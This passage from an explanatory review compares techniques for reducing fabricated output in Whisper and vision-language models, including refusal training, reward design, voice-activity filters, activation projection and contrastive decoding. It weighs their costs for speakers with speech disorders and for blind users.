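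The benefits may not extend far beyond the people who supply recordings. The models that Davudova and colleagues trained on stroke patients did poorly on dysarthric speakers who were not in the training data. Recording is also hard for the people who need it most. The German speaker could record only at home, with long breaks.

The speaker can catch a personal model's mistakes more easily than mistakes in a transcript in an office file. Condado and Lobo built an app that reads each transcript aloud in a synthetic voice, so Condado hears any mistake and can repeat the sentence.

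### Training a vision-language model to decline

The method for pictures that Ahmed and colleagues call TIDE has two stages. In the first, the model compares a question with five candidates, one of which is the right image. It gives each image a score sₖ for how well its internal representation matches that of the question, and training minimizes

L = −log [exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / 0.2)]

where s₀ is the score of the right image. If all five images score the same, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. It approaches zero as the right image pulls ahead. This stage changes only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model.

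In the second stage, each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of an unrelated kind. The model is trained to answer normally in the first case and to refuse in the other three. This stage trains small components added to the language model.

The team ran the full recipe 15 times on ten open models and tested it on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered 45.0 to 88.2% of the time as if a blank or wrong image supported the question. After training, they did so 2.9 to 18.1% of the time. The table shows detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

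| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication on blank images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Fabrication on unrelated images | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Fabrication on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstention on the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training helped least with wrong pictures of the expected kind, and the trained model still accepted about a quarter of them. Users most need the improvement here, because simple software can catch a black picture but can't catch these.

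False abstention was also unpredictable. Across four runs that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the least fabrication had the most false abstention. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44.3% of the questions it should have answered, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can reduce false abstention after training by making refusals slightly less probable, but some fabrication then returns.

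The second stage accounts for nearly all of the reduction in fabrication. On its own, the first stage raised Qwen's fabrication rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. That makes sense because a model that learns to pick the right picture out of five doesn't learn what to do when none of them is right. The team proves that a model that ignores its images cannot be optimal under this type of contrast, but the proof covers a different formula from the one in the recipe. When they trained with the formula from the proof, fabrication stayed near its original level.

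In further tests on a separate set of questions, the team varied only the second stage. Fabrication was 6.1% with all four kinds of image, and about the same (5.8%) when the wrong images were chosen at random instead of carefully matched. It rose to 77.3% when the team replaced the blank and wrong images with unanswerable questions about valid images, so practice at refusing is not enough. The model needs training on the same question with and without the evidence for an answer, much as Zolkepli's models needed the same phrase with and without a voice.

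Ahmed and colleagues tested blur, though not on blind people's photographs. When they blurred valid images, the total refusal rate, counting both false abstentions and justified refusals, rose from 29.2% to 63.0% for the full recipe and from 22.2% to 74.8% for the second stage alone. Suppose one in ten of a sighted user's photographs is blurred this badly, and one in two of a blind user's. With the full recipe, the app would refuse about 33% of the sighted user's photographs and about 46% of the blind user's.

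Many of those refusals would be right, since the unmodified model also got far fewer answers correct on heavily blurred images. But the recipe never deliberately pairs a blurred but readable image with its correct answer. Adding such pairs might protect blind users from needless refusals, much as the repeated-speech clips seem to have protected repetition.

### Rewarding a model for marking gaps

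A refusal discards everything in the picture, including the parts that are legible. The training method that He and colleagues developed for damaged documents works character by character instead. They first trained a small Qwen model on damaged words with written-out reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and software scores them. With r as the reward for one answer, its advantage is

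A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The reward combines three similarity scores, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer.

In the "Beautiful" example, where the "ti" is completely covered, a model that leaves spaces for those letters and handles the rest correctly scores 1 on all three measures. If it sorts the visible letters correctly but writes the full word, the final score drops to 0.78 and the average drops to 0.93.

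The formula for A magnifies that penalty, so it can discourage guessing despite being small. In a group with three correct answers and one guess, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and the guess gets −1.73. The penalty has less effect when the answers also differ in other ways, and none when every answer in the group contains the same guess.

The trained model averaged 58.05% on the team's benchmark, compared with 30.21% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most of that lead came from the first step, which brought the model to 52.20%, and some of the lead must come from practice with the unusual answer format. The choice of reward also clearly mattered. When the team rewarded the model only for clear characters, it scored 44.15% on unclear ones, compared with 61.34% with the full reward. The model read ordinary documents about as well as it had before training.

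He and colleagues damaged their documents artificially and did not test photographs taken by blind people. They also don't report how often the model left a blank for a readable character, which would be a small-scale form of false abstention. The middle category, for characters that are unclear but still recognizable, could still help a blind person check a medicine label. An app could read out the dose and warn that one digit is uncertain, instead of stating the dose confidently or refusing to read the label.

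## Changes to decoding and filtering that reduce fabrication

Most people who run Whisper or a vision-language model cannot retrain it, but they can change its input, change how it picks words, or edit its output. These changes take little effort and are easy to undo, but like retraining, they can delete real speech or override a correct guess.

### Filters around Whisper

A voice activity detector (VAD) can remove the parts of a recording that contain no speech before Whisper transcribes it, so the model has less audio for which it might fabricate text. A silence threshold makes Whisper's own software skip silences longer than a set number of seconds. A phrase filter deletes any text from the finished transcript that appears on a list of known fabrications.

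Barański and colleagues compared these methods on clips like those in their test of gaps. They added new noises around speech that Whisper transcribed correctly without added noise, so every error in the table comes from the noise or from the attempted fix. The middle column counts transcripts that contain a loop or a listed stock phrase.

| Method | Transcripts with detected fabrication | Word error rate |
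|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Silence threshold of 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC, an older VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero, a newer VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Loop and phrase filter | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and the filter together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros in the last two rows mean little, because the filter deletes exactly what the test counts. Word error rates are a better guide, and they show that the choice of detector matters a great deal. Silero did better than WebRTC, which left most of the errors in place. Adding the filter to Silero lowered the word error rate by another 1.5 points, although only 0.2% of transcripts had a detected fabrication with Silero alone. The drop was probably this large because a single loop can contain hundreds of wrong words. Running the recordings through a noise-removal program did not reduce fabrication.

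The phrase filter does much worse on recordings with no speech. Its list includes only phrases that appeared at least five times in transcripts of the team's speechless recordings and are improbable in ordinary English, with a log-probability below −10. The list therefore includes "thanks for watching" (−13.32) but not "thank you" (−9.22). Short common phrases excluded by the probability threshold made up at least 39% of everything Whisper fabricated on those recordings, and texts that occurred only once made up another third, so the filter would miss most of these fabrications. A similar list built by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered Whisper's average fabrication rate on three collections of everyday sounds only from 47% to 44%.

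Zolkepli warns that server software without Whisper's built-in filter, such as vLLM, also lacks these other protections unless the company running it adds them.

### Why a wider search makes fabrication worse

Beam search keeps several partial transcripts at each step, instead of committing to the most probable token, and returns the transcript with the highest overall probability. The number it keeps is called the beam size. A larger beam size often improves a transcript of clear speech, because the decoder can recover from an early mistake.

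In an earlier round of tests with added noise, Barański and colleagues found fabrication in 19.5% of transcripts with a beam size of one and 28.2% with a beam size of five. The increase came from stock phrases, which rose from about 5% to about 15% of all transcripts, while loops stayed at about 15%.

This fits the account of priors. After "thanks for", the word "watching" is almost certain, so the whole phrase has a high probability even if its first word matches the audio poorly. A search for the most probable complete transcript will find such phrases more often than a search that selects one token at a time.

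### What the filters cost atypical speakers

A voice activity detector (VAD) can only protect speakers whose voices it recognizes as speech. Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, using recordings from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of speech from people with speech disorders. One VAD marked about 8,000 of 825,000 recordings as containing no speech. Speech-language pathologists listened to 596 of those and heard speech in 47.7%. The mistakes were most common for people with vocal cord paralysis, multiple sclerosis or Down syndrome, and for people whose larynx had been removed.

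The VAD flagged only about 1% of the recordings as empty, and 47.7% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly rejected roughly one recording in 200. The team argues that atypical speech caused these mistakes, but the 47.7% figure doesn't establish this, and the study had no comparison group of typical speakers. If 0.5% of any collection is truly empty and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, about half its flags will be wrong, whoever is speaking.

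The results for individual speakers are more worrying. The team ran two detectors on 32,000 recordings from 20 people in the most affected groups. One would have rejected about 4,000 recordings (12.5%), and the other about 500 (1.6%). The team did not check how many of the rejected recordings contained speech, but both detectors were given the same recordings, so the gap comes from the detectors. Depending on the product, someone with an affected voice could lose anywhere from hardly any sentences to one in eight. Google's researchers did not use any VAD when preparing this collection, and suggest that a detector trained on impaired speech would probably work better.

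In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, skipping segments in which a voice activity detector (VAD) detected no speech stopped Whisper from writing text on silence, but the share of whispered clips that it lost rose from 7.7% to 23.4%. Whispering is only a stand-in for a weak or breathy voice, but both pose a similar problem for the detector.

For people who stutter, the main danger is a silent block, when the speaker is stuck and makes no sound. Cutting the block out of a recording removes no words, but software that mistakes it for the end of the sentence will miss everything that follows. That is probably why the voice assistant in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* cut off people who stutter so often, at a rate of 23.8%. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting how the assistant detected the end of speech removed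 79.1% of these cut-offs, which would leave a rate of about 5%.

Pattanayak and colleagues also ran the WebRTC detector at its strictest setting on 8,000 podcast clips, most of them labelled as containing stuttering. It removed 41% of the audio. The F1 score (which combines missed blocks and false alarms) of a program that looks for silent blocks then fell from 0.638 to 0.518. Adjusting the program's decision threshold recovered most of the loss. Lower scores matter to a therapist who wants software to count blocks, but the team did not produce transcripts, so they did not measure how many words a recognizer would lose.

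Filters that work on the transcript can delete real speech. A phrase filter can delete "thanks for watching" when someone really said it, and a loop filter can delete the repetitions of a person who stutters. Barański and colleagues reduce the first risk by checking whether the sounds of a listed phrase match the audio before deleting it. This check probably protects clear speakers best, since a phrase spoken with dysarthria may also match poorly and be deleted. Barański and colleagues do not report how much real speech their filter deleted, and no one else seems to have measured this for atypical speakers.

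### Hallucination Space Projection

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change Whisper's internal activations while it runs. Their method, Hallucination Space Projection, starts from two sets of speechless clips: those on which Whisper wrote text and those on which it correctly wrote nothing. They pair up clips from the two sets, subtract one decoder activation from the other, and find the few directions in which the pairs differ most. During transcription, the software removes those directions from the activation h:

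h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Each row of B is a direction of length one, and α sets how much to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4), the only direction is (1, 0) and α is 1, then h′ is (0, 4). For Whisper large-v3, the method removes four directions at the 28th decoder layer. This raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech, so its existing filter rejects more of the fabricated text.

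Applying the change to every recording also leads Whisper to reject real speech. A gated version applies it only if Whisper's first attempt gives at least a 5% probability of no speech. The table compares both versions with simpler methods on large-v3. The fabrication rates are averages over three collections of non-speech sounds, and the other columns show results on clean audiobook recordings.

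| Method | Fabricated text | Speech recordings rejected | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper | 47.2% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold (0.5) | 46.0% | 0.08% | 4.2% |
| External VAD (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Projection, gated | 4.1% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 10.5% | 13.0% |

The gated version fabricated slightly less than the external VAD, but it rejected about one audiobook recording in 35, while the VAD rejected none. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala call this a favourable trade-off. On these figures, though, the VAD is the better choice for anyone who can run one, at least for clear speech. Projection is more attractive where adding another program is impractical, or where the VAD fails to detect the speaker's voice.

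The share of real speech wrongly rejected also varies between models. On the smaller Whisper medium, a no-speech threshold of 0.4 rejected less than 1% of real speech, while gated projection rejected 4.1% of the clean audiobook recordings and 10.0% of a more difficult set. Because the rate more than doubled on the harder audiobooks, it could be much higher for slurred or hesitant speech, which the study did not test. The researchers suggest flagging doubtful segments for a person to check instead of discarding them, so that real speech flagged by mistake could still be recovered.

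Aparin and colleagues also steered Whisper's activations while monitoring its transcription of real speech in English and Chinese. Neither approach is designed for the most common failure in the aphasia recordings, where Whisper transcribed the words correctly and then added an invented ending. Rejecting the whole segment would delete the real words too.

### Comparing a picture with a worse one

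For vision-language models, the best-known method of this kind is contrastive decoding. The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the real image v and once with a comparison image v′, such as a distorted copy. It then favours words whose probability rises when the real image replaces the comparison:

score(y) = p(y | v)^(1+α) / p(y | v′)^α

With α = 1, the score is the squared probability with the real image divided by the probability with the distorted one. Two invented examples show how this can help or harm.

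| Picture | Word | Probability, real image | Probability, distorted image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake on a plate | fork | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| | cake | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.60 |
| A cropped Tide label | Tide | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| | Tidy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Without the contrast, the model writes "fork" because forks often appear near plates. The real image makes "cake" four times as probable, so the contrast corrects the mistake. However, the model's expectations can also be right, as when GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly completed a cropped Tide label. In that case, a decoder that penalizes expected words could replace the right brand with a wrong one.

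Bayes' rule explains both outcomes. Suppose the model's probabilities with the distorted image equal its prior, P(y). The probability with the real image, v, is then proportional to P(v | y) P(y), and the score with α = 1 is proportional to P(v | y)² P(y), so contrastive decoding counts the evidence from the image twice. This helps a model that gives images too little weight, but it makes a model that already weights them correctly rely too much on weak evidence.

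In the earlier example of a common phrase (prior 0.70) and a rare one (0.25), the common phrase was still the better guess when the evidence favoured the rare one by two to one. Counting that evidence twice turns two to one into four to one. The rare phrase then scores 1.00 (0.25 × 4) against 0.70 and is chosen, although it is correct only 41% of the time. Blurred and badly framed photographs often provide weak evidence like this.

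Contrastive decoding cannot help when the image contains no information. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, so the score reduces to the ordinary probability and the model writes what it would have written anyway. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a variant for text that adds a third set of probabilities, from a prompt that tells the model to abstain. These probabilities get more weight when the model is unsure of the answer both from memory and from the supplied document. The weights still depend on the model's confidence, which does not guarantee that a source is true.

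The score can also favor very unlikely words. A word with a probability of 0.01 with the real image and 0.0001 with the distorted one scores 1.0, which is higher than both "Tide" and "Tidy". Huang explains that the decoder therefore needs a limit that excludes words whose probability with the real image is too low.

### Results on photographs

In *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a distorted copy is a poor comparison because it still shows much of the original scene. When they asked a model to describe distorted copies, over 30% of the picture-related words matched its description of the original. Their method uses an unrelated photograph instead, which cut the overlap to about 0.1%. It skips the contrast wherever the two images give nearly the same probabilities, to avoid disturbing grammatical words such as "of".

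Guo and colleagues found that certain feed-forward layers push a model towards wrong answers. Their method, FADE, multiplies the output of one such layer by 1 − α and uses no comparison image. They set α to 0.6 for yes/no questions. For captions they set it to 1, which switches the layer off.

The table shows the share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture.

| Method | Model | Before | After |
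|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | LLaVA-1.5 | 54.6% | 43.8% |
| Unrelated image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 39.4% |
| FADE | LLaVA-1.5 | 49.8% | 46.6% |
| FADE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| FADE | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| FADE | InternVL3-8B | 29.2% | 31.0% |

Both methods helped LLaVA-1.5, an old model, more than the newer ones, and FADE made InternVL3 slightly worse. Some of the gain from the unrelated image may also come from squaring the word probabilities, which makes unlikely words rarer whatever the comparison image shows. Zhao and colleagues let the model choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Guo and colleagues always took the most probable word, and LLaVA-1.5's fabrication rate in their tests was about five points lower even before they applied their method.

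Contrasting the image with a distorted copy gave inconsistent results across models. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it raised LLaVA-1.5's fabrication rate from 49.8% to 58.6% but cut Qwen3-VL's from 57.4% to 26.6%. They do not report how many of the real objects Qwen3-VL still mentioned, so the drop may partly reflect less detailed captions. VISTA, another method they tested, lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate to 19.2%, partly by describing less. The share of real objects that its captions mentioned fell from 80.6% to 62.6%.

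Speed matters in a phone app. FADE took 122 milliseconds per answer on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 118 for the unmodified model and 285 for contrasting with a distorted copy of the image. Zhao and colleagues report that processing both images together limits the extra time to about 10%. Neither team tested blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people, where double-counting weak evidence should do the most harm.

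### Opposite results in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried several such changes on scanned books. Two of them, VCD and M3ID, are forms of contrastive decoding. VCD compares the page with a distorted copy, and M3ID compares it with no image. In a third, a language model corrected the finished transcript without seeing the page. The table shows how the median character error rate changed, in percentage points, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Negative numbers are improvements.

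| Script and model | VCD | M3ID | Correction without the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −1.06 | −0.28 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −1.73 | −0.02 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.87 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.50 | +2.91 | +2.38 |

M3ID helped both models in Greek and harmed both in Arabic. VCD helped in Arabic and had no clear effect in Greek, where the small increases could be due to chance. Correction without the page improved four of the study's seven systems in Greek and made six worse in Arabic. Since the corrector can rely only on which text is likely, any gain comes from rewrites that happened to be right.

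Another test restricted the models' output to the script of the page. In Arabic this hardly affected the two Qwen models, but in Greek it raised their median error rates by more than 60 points. The smaller model's vocabulary has only 769 tokens that fit Greek, compared with 4,197 for Arabic, so the restriction probably left it without the tokens it normally uses to write Greek words. Each of these methods needs testing on the model and kind of document it will be used with. These tests measured character errors in general, so they do not show whether any of the changes reduced fabrication.

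### Confidence and repeated answers

A less intrusive option is to leave the text unchanged and warn the reader about doubtful parts. The simplest warning uses the probability the model assigned to each word. But a high probability can come from the input or, as with Whisper's stock phrases, from the model's prior, and the reader can't tell which from the probability alone.

Comparing a word's probability with and without the image is more informative, but it works better for some models than others. In Karamolegkou and colleagues' Greek books, olmOCR's wrong words depended little on the image and Qwen3-VL-8B's depended on it much more, so a warning based on this comparison could catch some of olmOCR's wrong words but would miss many of Qwen's. It would also flag correct guesses such as "Tide", whose probability fell when the real image replaced the distorted one.

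Another approach is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose the input contains no evidence and the model samples from its prior. If its most likely answer has a probability of 50%, five runs will all give that answer only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the answers will usually differ and reveal the guess. If the probability is 95%, all five runs will give that answer 77% of the time, and the guess will look reliable. Repeated runs therefore work best for names, numbers and other details that the model cannot easily predict, and worst for stock phrases and famous brands.

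Comparing answers from different models helps catch fabrication only if the models have learned different expectations. Disagreement between models exposed the words they had invented for an illegible patch in Uruguay's police records, but three of four models gave the same wrong brand for the cropped pack of Sprite Zero. Huang makes the same point about text, where several answers may repeat one memorized error and several search results may derive from one article.

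### Showing blind users where descriptions disagree

Chen and colleagues asked fifteen blind and low-vision people to try summaries that include this kind of comparison. Each summary drew on nine descriptions from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Another model sorted their content into points of agreement, points of disagreement and details that only one model mentioned. The participants also tried a plain list of all nine descriptions.

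Most of the extra claims they flagged with the list or the summary were unreliable. The table counts flags over 45 viewings in each condition and leaves out matters of opinion.

| | Single description | List of nine | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were right | 78% | 80% | 88% |

The results were especially good for poor-quality photographs. Participants correctly flagged 49 claims about them with the summary, compared with 11 with a single description, while false alarms rose only from three to four. This fits the account of priors if weak evidence makes each model rely more on its own priors, though the larger number of descriptions may explain part of the gain. Thirteen of the fifteen participants found the plain list too long, because a screen reader reads everything in order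 and they had to remember each description.

Disagreement between models can also show a user what to check. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a bottle was square or round. He could settle this by holding the bottle, and said he would then put less trust in the model that got it wrong.

But participants relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which accounted for 112 of the 118 claims they flagged using the summary. One flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Another said she felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on. That feeling would be misplaced for a product like the Sprite Zero pack. The study counted the claims people flagged but not the errors they missed, so it does not show how often agreement misled them.

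The way a tool counts agreement can add to the problem. Chen and colleagues' tool could show support for a claim as a percentage of nine descriptions, three from each of three models. Runs of the same model are not independent, so a mistake that only one model makes, but makes every time, would show 33% support. The tool could also show which model made each claim, which makes this repetition visible. To catch a mistake that all three models share, the user needs evidence from outside the models, such as a barcode, the feel of the package or a sighted person.
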